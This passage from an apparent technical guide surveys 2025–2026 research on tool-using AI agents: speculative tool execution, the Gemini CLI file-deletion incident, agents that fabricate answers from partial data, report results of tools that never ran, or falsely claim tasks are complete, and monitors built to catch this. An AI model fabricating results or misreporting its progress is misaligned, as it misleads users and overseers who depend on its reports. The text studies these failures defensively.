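The frozen predictor's match rate fell only slightly, from 59.1% to 57.3%, while the updated predictor's rose to 66.4%. At step 500, the frozen predictor still saved 2.2 seconds per run, compared with 3.9 for the updated one. In this design, an outdated predictor only reduces the time saved, because the check catches its errors. Without the check, the agent would base its decisions on those errors.

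A separate predictor may differ from the agent even before any training. In *Speculate While You Reason*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict an agent's next tool call. On one set of search questions, the agent predicted its own next call correctly 25.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the best smaller model from the same family. They then trained a single model to solve tasks and predict its own next call, using its current runs as training data. Across five sets of tasks, this raised exact matches from 44.1% to 61.2% without lowering the success rate.

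A predictor can also improve from experience without retraining. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave their predictor a record of earlier runs, including its own mistakes. On simulated household tasks, its rate of exact matches rose from 16.3% to 40.0%.

### What makes it safe

The design rests on the following conditions:

- The real measurement always arrives. The tool runs at every step, however confident the predictor is.
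- Nothing irreversible happens before it arrives.
- A mismatch discards everything the agent built on the prediction.

When all of these conditions hold, the agent commits to each action with the same information it would have had after waiting. Researchers call this lossless, meaning no worse than waiting, but that may not be good enough because the check can't be more reliable than the measurement it uses. If the invoice agent correctly predicts the reply "accepted", the prediction passes the check even if the ledger lacks the entry.

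The simplest way to prevent irreversible effects is to limit what may run early. Li and colleagues point out that asking a language model to continue from a predicted output is always safe, because it changes nothing outside the model. Running a tool early is safe only if the tool just reads data. Their software keeps a fixed list of read-only actions for each environment and runs no other actions early. It uses an early result only if every parameter of the call matches.

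*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to a pair of models. A small model does the task and reads whatever it needs, but the software holds the first action that would change something, such as a refund, until a large model has reviewed it. This avoids running the large model on steps the software can still undo, while letting it review the action before it takes effect.

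A high confidence score cannot replace such a list. In the *SPECMEM* simulation, running every accepted draft early caused 124 wrong irreversible actions. Holding back drafts with low confidence reduced the harm, but only a rule based on each tool's declared effects eliminated it. That rule works only if someone has declared those effects correctly.

Even a correctly labelled read-only call can have an irreversible effect, because it reveals the agent's query to the service that receives it. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that looks ahead might also search for apartments and loan rates. It may never use the results, but the search provider now has reason to think that the user is short of money. In a test with 30 invented tasks, a language model that saw only the outgoing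 calls identified the sensitive fact behind the task 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed, and 97% of the time when it also searched ahead. Allowing only read-only tools left the rate at 97%, while rewriting sensitive queries in general terms before sending them lowered it to 53%.

### Private copies and ordered commits

Lists of read-only actions exclude many slow commands, such as builds and test suites, that write files as they run. In the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, 17% of calls took 97% of tool time. Some of these calls, such as those that train a model, have results that depend on facts that aren't in the agent's history, so the agent must run the command to learn the result.

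Chen and colleagues run a predicted command in a private copy of the file system. The software keeps the result only if the agent then gives exactly that command and the real files still match the version that was copied. The file check is needed because a test that starts before an edit is applied runs on the old code, even if the agent then asks for that same test. The software must not run a command early if the copy can't contain its effects.

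Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, run several future commands in separate copies and may finish them in any order, but they commit the results strictly in the order in which the agent asks for them. Before each commit, the software checks that:

- the agent really gave this command;
- every file the command read is still current, and every file it looked for and didn't find is still missing;
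- the output is complete and in the expected form;
- the changes the command made still apply.

If the software can't trace what a command reads, or can't undo its effects, the command waits for its normal turn.

This system uses a predicted output only to guess the next command. The output that enters the agent's history always comes from a real execution, so a wrong prediction does limited damage. If the software mispredicts what a test will print, the agent can still use the test's actual result, because the test really ran. The software has to discard only the later commands it guessed from the misprediction.

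Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of these checks and found that the software had never accepted a wrong result, which puts the error rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. Their longest task had 7,677 recorded tool calls, so the audit can't rule out a handful of wrong results in a run of that length. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies of seven types, such as a file that changes after a command has read it, and the software caught all of them. The designers chose the types themselves, so this is weaker evidence about types they didn't think of. On three sets of programming tasks, agents worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast.

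### Accepting a near match

Exact matching rejects many predictions over details that don't matter. For example, a test report may differ from the predicted one only in how many seconds the test took. Yu and colleagues remove durations, process numbers and temporary file paths before comparing reports, but still require the failed tests and error types to match. This is nearly as safe as exact matching, as long as no later step needs the removed fields.

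Saberi and colleagues go further and accept a predicted search answer if its words overlap enough with those of the real one. Two correct answers rarely have identical wording, so requiring an exact match would reject many good predictions. In a sample of 500 decisions, 99.6% of the answers the rule accepted were correct matches, and it accepted 91% of all correct matches. The agent's final answers were as accurate as they were without predictions. When the agent relied on unchecked predictions alone, the share of exactly correct final answers on one set of questions fell from 68.7% to 38.7%.

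An error rate of 0.4% adds up over a long run. If errors are independent, ten accepted predictions have a 3.9% chance of including at least one wrong one. Word overlap is also a poor guide when a single word can change the meaning. "Paid on 3 March" and "paid on 8 March" are almost identical, so a rule based on word overlap needs a stricter test for numbers, names and the word "not".

Ye and colleagues' system compares next actions instead of outputs. An agent may open the same file next whether a test suite reports two failures or three, in which case the system can use the file it has already fetched. Exact matching would discard that work. But an identical next action doesn't show that the difference is harmless, because the output stays in the history and later actions may depend on it. Suppose the invoice agent predicts "posted as entry 4107" and the real reply is "posted as entry 4170".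 Its next action is to open the next invoice either way, but if the predicted reply stays in its notes, it may reverse the wrong entry a hundred steps later.

Ye and colleagues avoid this by always updating the agent's state from the real output, and any system that keeps work after a near match should do the same. Montgomery and colleagues need the stricter rule because their agents learn from the runs, so any text an agent wrote in response to a wrong prediction would become training data.

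Wang and colleagues use an even looser check, in which the large model keeps any step drafted by the small model that it considers valid, even if it would have chosen a different one. On customer-service tasks for an airline, the pair succeeded in 86.0% of runs, the same as the large model alone, and took 126 seconds instead of 305. On longer business tasks, where the small model alone succeeded 6.8% of the time and the large one 15.2%, the pair closed only 44% of the gap. Accepting any plausible step may let through some of the small model's mistakes.

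Ye and colleagues also tested a design with no rollback, in which a fast model adjusted an operating system's scheduler every second and a slower, better model overwrote its setting every 10 to 15 seconds. Over a 20-second test, the 95th-percentile response time averaged 37.9 milliseconds, compared with 54.0 when the slow model worked alone. Acting before the check made sense because a poor setting did little harm in a few seconds and the next one replaced it completely. A payment to the wrong account is different because a later payment doesn't replace it.

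## Recognise when an expected result has been recorded as an observed one

An agent can replace a measurement with a prediction without anyone choosing to. It may expect a command to succeed, write its next step on that assumption, and never check, so its history reads as if it had observed a success. Software designed to run ahead on a predicted tool result stores the prediction separately, compares it with the real output when that arrives, and rolls back if the prediction was wrong. The agent's assumed success isn't marked as a prediction, so it doesn't trigger a rollback.

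### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost his files while trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works at the command line. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* attributes the account to Gupta himself. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells it as follows:

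1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder.
2. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
3. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked.
4. It ran commands to move the files. By Gupta's analysis, Windows renames a file when the destination folder doesn't exist. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.
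5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched for the files, failed to find them, and reported that it had lost his data.

The files may have disappeared in some way other than overwriting. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, one reader wrote that Windows refuses to move several files at once to a folder that doesn't exist. Another pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, and that no such file appears in the log. The agent itself said only that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". Gupta's main criticism applies however the files disappeared, because the agent never confirmed that the folder existed before it moved files into it.

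The agent did run one check. As Vanlightly describes in *Remediation*, it listed the old folder, saw no files, and concluded that this stage was complete. But the old folder would be empty whether the files had been moved or destroyed. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened. The agent may not have been able to do that, since it told Gupta that security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it was sending files to a place it couldn't read, and it should have asked Gupta to look there first.

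The agent's expectation was reasonable, since Montgomery and colleagues' predictor was right about this command 96.7% of the time. That accuracy didn't help here, because an agent that always expects success is wrong whenever the command fails, which is when it needs to do something else. Checking was worthwhile despite the high accuracy, because listing a folder takes a second or two and lost files can be hard to replace.

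The agent couldn't repair the damage either, because its record of where the files were consisted of moves that hadn't happened. Vanlightly recommends backups and version histories that don't depend on the agent's record.

### Incomplete data

A tool can also return real but incomplete output, which the agent then treats as complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how agents respond to this and other faults. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool call in each run go wrong. They graded the final answers from 2,100 such runs as correct, as honest failures, or as fabricated, meaning that the agent asserted wrong or unsupported values as fact.

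DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Haiku found the correct answer nearly as often as DeepSeek, in 63% of runs compared with 68%, but fabricated answers more than three times as often. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it fabricates an answer when it fails.

The fabrication rate also depended on the kind of fault. When the tool returned part of the data without an error message, 38.3% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended in an honest failure. In one run with partial data, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a broad word for this, since the agent invented nothing and added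 correctly, but it had no grounds for calling the result a total.

The figure of 38.3% probably understates the problem, because this fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the output had only one row. But the type of fault accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

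Faults of different types also tend to strike different tools, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only the content of the faulty reply varied:

| Reply from the tool | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

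The agents fabricated less than half as often when a tool explicitly refused to return data as when it returned partial data. They also gave more correct answers, presumably because the refusal sent them to look for another source, which every task offered. A tool that can detect that its output is incomplete should therefore return an error instead of the fragment, or at least attach a warning. Refusals made little difference for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 33% of runs even after a refusal.

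Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it, without retrying or mentioning a problem. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that agents fabricate under pressure after many failed attempts. The comparison doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest, because partial data never causes a visible failure, so runs with partial data are always in the group with few repeats.

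Repeating the call wouldn't have helped much with partial data, because the tool in this experiment returned the same damaged output every time. An agent needs an independent check, such as a separate query for the number of rows in the table. If the agent received 100 rows, a count of 200 would show that its sum isn't the total.

### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that compares an agent's final answer with what its tools returned. Most of this comparison runs in ordinary code:

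- It extracts the main values in the answer and sends the answer back if none of them appears in any tool output.
- If the answer contains no value it can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
- If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, it recomputes the figure from the rows the agent received.

A second, stronger language model then checks whether the answer addresses the user's question. The agent may revise a rejected answer once. The monitor also uses the stronger model during the run to advise the agent after the first visible error.

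In an early version, the second model judged directly whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model could not determine the right answer, whereas code can check whether a number appears in a tool's output.

With the full monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the language model's check of the final answer, fabrication fell only to 13.4%, so the code accounts for only part of the reduction. The gain in correct answers came mainly from the two Llama models. Claude Haiku gave fewer fabricated answers but also about six percentage points fewer correct ones.

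The monitor did little about partial data, the fault that caused the most fabrication. The fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the language model's final check it didn't fall at all. In 224 of 324 runs the monitor never intervened, because it acts only after an error and a truncated table doesn't produce one. Recomputing the sum doesn't help either, since the code adds up the same incomplete rows and gets the same $32,000. The rule about values would also pass an answer with one real figure and two invented ones, because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool output.

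A simple instruction succeeded and failed in similar cases. Kaynar and colleagues told the agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. The instruction cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but fabrication with partial data stayed about the same (38% without the instruction and 40% with it), perhaps because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed.

### Results from tools that never ran

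Agents sometimes report a tool's result when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents, most built on models from 2025 or earlier, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, between 0 and 42.5% of runs ended with such a report. These figures are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

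The cause lay partly in the harness, the software that passes text between the model and its tools. The model requested a tool by writing a line that began with "Action:" and finished by writing one that began with "Final Answer:". If it wrote both in one response, the harness accepted the final answer and ended the run without executing the action. No tool ran in 469 runs of the commercial models, and in 462 of those the model had written the action and the final answer together. Any temperature or appointment number in such an answer was the model's prediction of what the tool would return.

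Changing the harness can change how a model behaves. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls, which makes each tool request a separate kind of message. Gurram suggests other fixes, such as cutting off the model's text as soon as it has written an action, or rejecting a final answer that follows an action the software hasn't executed. The harness doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o called a tool in every run under the same rules.

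Ordinary evaluation can miss this failure. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. 63.4% of the answers passed a simple text comparison, which looked for words from a description of the task. Only 5.6% passed a stricter check of which tools had run, with which inputs, and whether the values in the answer came from their outputs, because the model had executed no tool in 94% of the runs. Its answers passed the text comparison because they named the right city or event. Human annotators who saw only the task descriptions also accepted some answers for which no tool had run.

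The failure can look like a strength. In another test, Gurram changed one input of an agent's first tool call, for instance from London to Manchester. This hardly hurt Gemini-2.0-Flash's performance, because the model rarely made a tool call that could be changed. In an earlier analysis of the same data, it had appeared to reject 95% of the faulty inputs.

Newer models also report results they don't have. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 that helps engineers choose settings for 3D printing in metal. The agent reported its tools' results faithfully, but when the researchers took the tools away, the same model fabricated tool calls or outputs in 80% of runs. They added a guard to the chat software to screen answers when no tool has returned a usable result. The guard blocked every fabricated tool call and none of 29 legitimate answers that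 needed no tool, but it caught only some of the other unsupported predictions.

A guard can also be too crude. Gurram tested one that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned, including list numbers and parts of dates. In a comparison run without the guard, the agent got only 24% of the withheld tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. These percentages rely on labels from the unreliable text comparison, but treating list numbers as data is a real defect. A useful check has to identify which numbers in an answer should come from a tool.

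### How a model's own text can become evidence

A language model works from a single sequence of text, called its context, that contains both what it has written and what its tools have returned. Chat software labels each part with its source, but the model predicts what comes next from all of it. If the model has written that a folder now exists, that sentence influences its next step much as a tool's confirmation would.

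Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this problem in their 2021 paper *Shaking the Foundations*. A model learns from records of people who often knew more than the record shows, so a person's action in the record is evidence of what that person had seen. An action the model writes itself is not evidence that anything was seen, but a model that continues the text as it would a person's record treats it as if it were.

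For example, suppose that commands to create a folder succeed 90% of the time. In the records, people who see that the folder exists go on to move files into it 99% of the time, and people who see that it doesn't exist do so 5% of the time. Somebody who reads "move the files" in one of these records can infer that the folder exists with a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.99}{0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.05} = 99.4\%$$

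This inference is sound because the person had looked. If an agent writes "move the files" without looking, the probability is still 90%. An agent that reads its own line as if it came from the records will raise the probability to 99.4%. If it counts a second move command as separate evidence, it will reach 99.97%, although it has learned nothing since it tried to create the folder. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model treat its own actions as interventions, which change the world but reveal nothing about what it was like beforehand. The agent may still learn from the tool's reply.

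Neither Kaynar and colleagues nor Gurram tests this explanation directly, and simpler ones may account for some of their results. Commands usually succeed, so a model that has seen many records of them will expect success even if it draws no conclusions from its own text. A model's own text can also make fabrication less likely. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%. Written reasoning lets the agent note that a result looks incomplete, and that note then stays in the context too.

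### Reading back

The most direct protection is for the agent to read back what each write was meant to change before taking a step that depends on it. For example, it lists a folder after creating it and opens the ledger entry after running a posting command.

To confirm a write, the agent has to use a read whose result would differ if the write had failed. For example, it can count files before moving them, then compare that number with the count in the new folder. If 40 files left the old folder and the new one contains one or none, the agent should stop at once.

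It is safer for software to compare the expected result with the observed one, because an agent can look at the right evidence and ignore it. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files in an online storage service. It tried to add the files to a collection and received empty replies. It then listed the collections, found only the default one, and reported success anyway. In another run, the model had the service's documentation, used the correct commands, read back the contents of the new collection and passed. The documentation probably explains most of the difference, but the first run shows that having an agent read back the result isn't enough on its own.

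Pysklo and colleagues grade such runs by copying the database before and after the task and listing every difference. A run passes only if the list includes every required change and no unexpected ones. A working agent's software could do the same for a folder or a small table. This would also catch damage that a narrower check misses, such as a correct new entry that has replaced an old one.

Reading back after each write takes time, but some writes can share a check. If no invoice depends on the one before it, the agent could compare the ledger with its own list after every 50 invoices. It would have discovered the locked accounting period after invoice 250, with 39 entries missing instead of 289. Creating a folder and moving files into it can't share a check, because the move may destroy the files if the folder wasn't created.

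An agent can also read back too early, while the command is still queued. It should then wait and read again before resending the command.

### Labels and empty results

The agent's notes should label each measurement with the tool, the exact inputs and the time, and each prediction with the word "predicted" and whatever the agent based it on. The software should write these labels from its own log of executed calls, since a model that invents a tool's result can invent the label too. The agent can then see how long ago it last checked a value, and an answer guard can identify which numbers a tool returned.

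The label should include the inputs, because a real result can come from the wrong ones. In Gurram's test with altered inputs, the agent asked about the weather in London and received real data for Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, agents failed 67% of the tasks they had solved without the alteration. They rarely repeated the call with the right input. Software could catch this error by comparing the city in the executed call with the city in the user's question, but checking only that the temperature appears in some tool output would miss it.

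An empty result needs its own label, because it can mean that nothing is there or that the agent looked in the wrong place. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) gives an example from a simulated factory. A user asked about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent queried the database for "BOND-1", a name it had made up. The database listed the station as "S4", so the query returned zero rows. The agent reported that the station had no recorded problems and that its quality was excellent, but the station had the highest rate of problems on the line that week.

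The agent should treat zero rows as unknown until it has confirmed that the query could have found something. It can look up the station's name in the list of stations, or run the same query for a week when it knows there were problems. A tool that accepts only valid station identifiers makes this check unnecessary, because a made-up identifier can no longer return zero rows and be mistaken for a station without problems. Chethan found that the model invented 43% of the identifiers it used when the tool accepted any text, and none when the tool accepted only identifiers from the factory's list. The second figure follows almost automatically from the design, and the agent can still choose a valid identifier for the wrong station.

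## Decide when self-estimated progress may stop or continue a task

An agent with accurate notes can still misjudge how much of the task is done, and a wrong estimate can end the run before anyone checks. Agent software uses such estimates in several decisions:

- **Stopping.** The run ends when the agent indicates that it has finished.
- **Continuing.** The agent builds on its last change because it believes the change helped.
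- **Calling a person.** The agent hands the task over when it expects to fail.
- **Accepting work.** The software passes on a result that the agent, or another copy of the same model, rates highly.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used frameworks for building agents end a run. In 13 of them, the run ends on a signal from the model, such as a fixed phrase, a call to a special "finish" tool, or a reply that doesn't call any tool. Three use their own rule, and the documentation for the last one was inconclusive. They picked the frameworks by hand, so the count isn't an estimate for all agent software. They also read the code of OpenHands, a coding agent that marks a run as finished when its model replies with text and doesn't call a tool, even though it has a separate status for agents that are stuck.

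### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate qualities of a good success estimate. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70% succeed. Its scores discriminate well if successful tasks tend to score higher than failed ones, even when the scores are too high or too low overall.

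*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell feasible tasks from blocked ones, uses the standard measures of both. The measure of discrimination is called AUROC. If $p^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen success and $p^-$ that of a randomly chosen failure, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^+ = p^-)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Expected calibration error measures calibration. It groups the predictions into ten bins by stated probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

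If 28% of tasks succeed, an agent that always predicts a 28% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. An agent that predicts 99% for every task that succeeds and 98% for every task that fails has an AUROC of 1, but its estimates average about 70 points too high.

Real scores can be well calibrated but barely distinguish successes from failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) turned the probabilities that small coding models assign to their own output into estimates of success. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, the calibration error was only 0.2 percentage points, but the AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

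Calibration is much easier to repair. An engineer who has past tasks with known outcomes can fit a curve that converts the agent's scores into probabilities of success, commonly with Platt scaling. A higher score still gives a higher probability, so the ranking stays the same.

A good ranking is enough to choose which ten of 100 results a person should check, and calibration is enough to estimate how many of the 100 will fail. Accepting every result that scores above a threshold requires both. The scores must be calibrated because the threshold is a probability, chosen according to how harmful an error would be. They must also discriminate between good and bad results, because otherwise the calibrated scores all lie near the average and the software accepts either everything or nothing. Deciding whether to stop or continue requires a narrower kind of discrimination, between finished and unfinished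 states of the same task.

### Accepting finished work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 write patches for 100 difficult programming tasks. A new agent built on the same model then read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. This reviewer had read-only access to the code, so it couldn't see test results.

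| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their rankings were close to chance. With 100 tasks, the rankings are imprecise, and the 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

Across the three models, about 28 of every 100 patches worked and 72 failed. The reviewers rated about 52 of those failures (72%) at 0.7 or higher. If the software accepts every patch rated that high, only 35% of the accepted patches (28 of 80) work, even if all the good patches pass. Accepting everything without a review would give 28%. At least 65% of the accepted patches are bad, so a test that catches every bad patch is worth running on each of them unless it costs more than 65% of the damage a bad patch does.

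Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In this adversarial review, the reviewers rated about 32 failing patches (45%) at 0.7 or higher, instead of 52. At best, 28 of the 60 accepted patches (47%) would work. The review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Adversarial review lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so the ranking didn't improve. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but Platt scaling of the ordinary ratings reduced it to 0.01 without a second review. Because the ratings barely separate working patches from failing ones, most of the rescaled ratings must lie near 35%. Their average is right, but they are almost no help to the owner in choosing patches.

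Looking for bugs may have helped the other two models distinguish failed patches from working ones. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini's fell by 18 and 5 points, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Neither difference is statistically significant.

An adversarial review may be more useful for the bugs it finds than for its score. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a book identifier available in search results on the website Open Library. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, plausible change and gave it 85%. The adversarial reviewer traced the code further, found that a later step would leave out the identifier, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. A test or a person can confirm a bug like this even if the reviewer's score is unreliable.

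Asking a different model for the estimate isn't a reliable fix. In a smaller comparison of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches at 74% on average and Gemini's at 51%, but Gemini rated GPT's patches at 91% and its own at 72%. When all three models predicted the outcomes before any work started, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models make similar errors, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

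These results support accepting code based on tests that the agent didn't write, and using a review only to find reasons for rejection. An owner who still wants to accept work rated above some threshold should first collect outcomes for a few hundred past results and check what share of those above the threshold succeeded. For these models, that share would have been at most 35%.

### Stopping

A false completion is a claim that a task is finished when an outside check shows it isn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for such claims in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a database records what the agent changed. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were false completions. Some agents had read data but changed nothing. Language models that judged the runs tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence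 of success. Easier tasks had more false completions, because agents claimed to be done after very little exploration.

Robots controlled by language models make this error too. In the simulated trials of *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed at all sometimes judged that it had succeeded, and DeepSeek V3.1 judged so in every trial. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in *Done, But Not Sure*. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error only four times.

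Wang and colleagues tested whether such errors depend on the stage of the task. They used a benchmark in which agents solve problems for simulated customers of a phone company. Each agent had to end every message with a label showing whether it needed information, was ready to act, had acted but wasn't finished, or had completed the task.

Wang and colleagues found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state before they looked at the agent's label. A task was complete when the benchmark's conditions held, such as the customer's connection having reached the required speed. In 20 tasks, the agent also had to transfer the customer to a person. The environment's state doesn't distinguish between the first two labels, so either counted as correct before the first action.

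| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

The older GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5 misidentified the stage mid-task, once they had started to act. GPT-6 Astra made nearly all its errors at the end. Claude Opus 5 was also less accurate at the end, with 94.7% correct mid-task and 63.6% after completion. Four other models usually omitted the label.

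The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude a formatting problem. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, which the program that read the labels rejected, so it scored 0% at every stage until Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper. A loop that required the label in its exact form would never have detected one.

For a rule that ends the run, the direction of errors matters more than their frequency. Among the models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage the task had already passed, and 10 to 18% were for completion. GPT-6 Astra never labeled the task complete in 726 mid-task messages. A loop that stopped when Astra labeled the task complete would rarely stop too early, but would often keep running after the work was done.

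Some of these late errors may come from a different definition of "completed". GPT-6 Astra never used the label after transferring a customer (18 messages) or before the customer confirmed that the problem was solved (42 messages). It was right in 65 of the other 75 messages. Waiting for the customer's confirmation is sensible, even if the database already shows a working connection. The pattern depends on the setting, since Claude Opus 5 labelled 98.8% of finished tasks correctly in a second test with scripted conversations.

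In another scripted experiment, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool the agent still needed and told the agent that another system was responsible for the remaining step. The share of messages falsely claiming that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the same work remained unfinished. The invoice agent might also report success if it lost access to the posting command halfway through.

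Software can simply refuse to end the run until an outside check passes. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested how much this helps with PushBench, a set of tasks that each require a certain number of items. In one group of tasks, the agent had to find between 10 and 100 matching files or other items in a code repository. In the other, it had to complete between 3 and 20 small units of work, such as correcting a field in a table. A program counted how many different items were valid. The researchers ran three GPT models in two agent frameworks, with these success rates:

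| Who controls the end of the run | Finding items | Units of work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 3–31% | 0% |
| Software that blocks early stopping | 3–47% | 0% |
| Software that also tracks verified progress | 69–78% | 25–50% |

Preventing an agent from stopping early keeps it from falsely declaring a task complete, but it still may not make progress. About 87% of GPT-4.1-mini's submissions were duplicates of items it had already found. The tracking software kept a list of accepted items, filtered out repeats, and moved the agent on to search pages it hadn't seen. For tasks divided into units of work, it returned the agent to the first unfinished unit and made sure the agent ran the check. Because the software did some of the agent's work, better counting explains only part of the gain.

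A general memory system sometimes worked at least as well as the tracking software. With one, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 72% of the search tasks. It also succeeded in 42 to 46% of the work tasks, compared with 25% for the tracking software. But GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in at most 6% of the search tasks with memory, compared with 72% with the tracking software. The commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI found 50 items in many tasks but found 100 in only three of nine. Adding a checklist to their instructions didn't help.

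An agent's claim that it has finished should therefore trigger a check instead of ending the run, and a failed check should return the missing items. The invoice agent's software could send back the 289 missing invoice numbers so that the agent doesn't have to guess which invoices to post again. The software should also limit the number of steps and report the task as unfinished if the agent reaches that limit. Cai and colleagues note that their method requires a check that works during the run. If only a person can judge the result, the software should mark the task as "claimed complete" until that person has reviewed it.

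### Continuing

An agent working on an open-ended goal may never reach a point where a check can confirm that the task is finished, so in each round it needs evidence that the previous one helped. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, let an agent edit the sign-up pages of a web app for six rounds per run. A program that the agent couldn't access simulated visitors and counted how many signed up, starting from an average of 33. They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change and ran each three times.

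The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes had no effect or reduced sign-ups. When the software used the agent's claims to decide which changes to keep, it kept every one. Sign-ups rose to an average peak of 95 and then fell to 77. In one run, the agent removed unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added testimonials and other plausible touches, calling each one an improvement, and sign-ups fell to 91.

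A stronger model that read all the files and changes did only somewhat better. It accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of those that did, and sign-ups ended at 87. When the software instead kept only changes that had raised the measured number of sign-ups, that number couldn't fall, and it ended at 113.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose requirements it could check in the files, such as a form with an email field, and it made no errors. On the first task, it could detect how long a page was but not how visitors would respond to the length, so a better judge would face the same limit.

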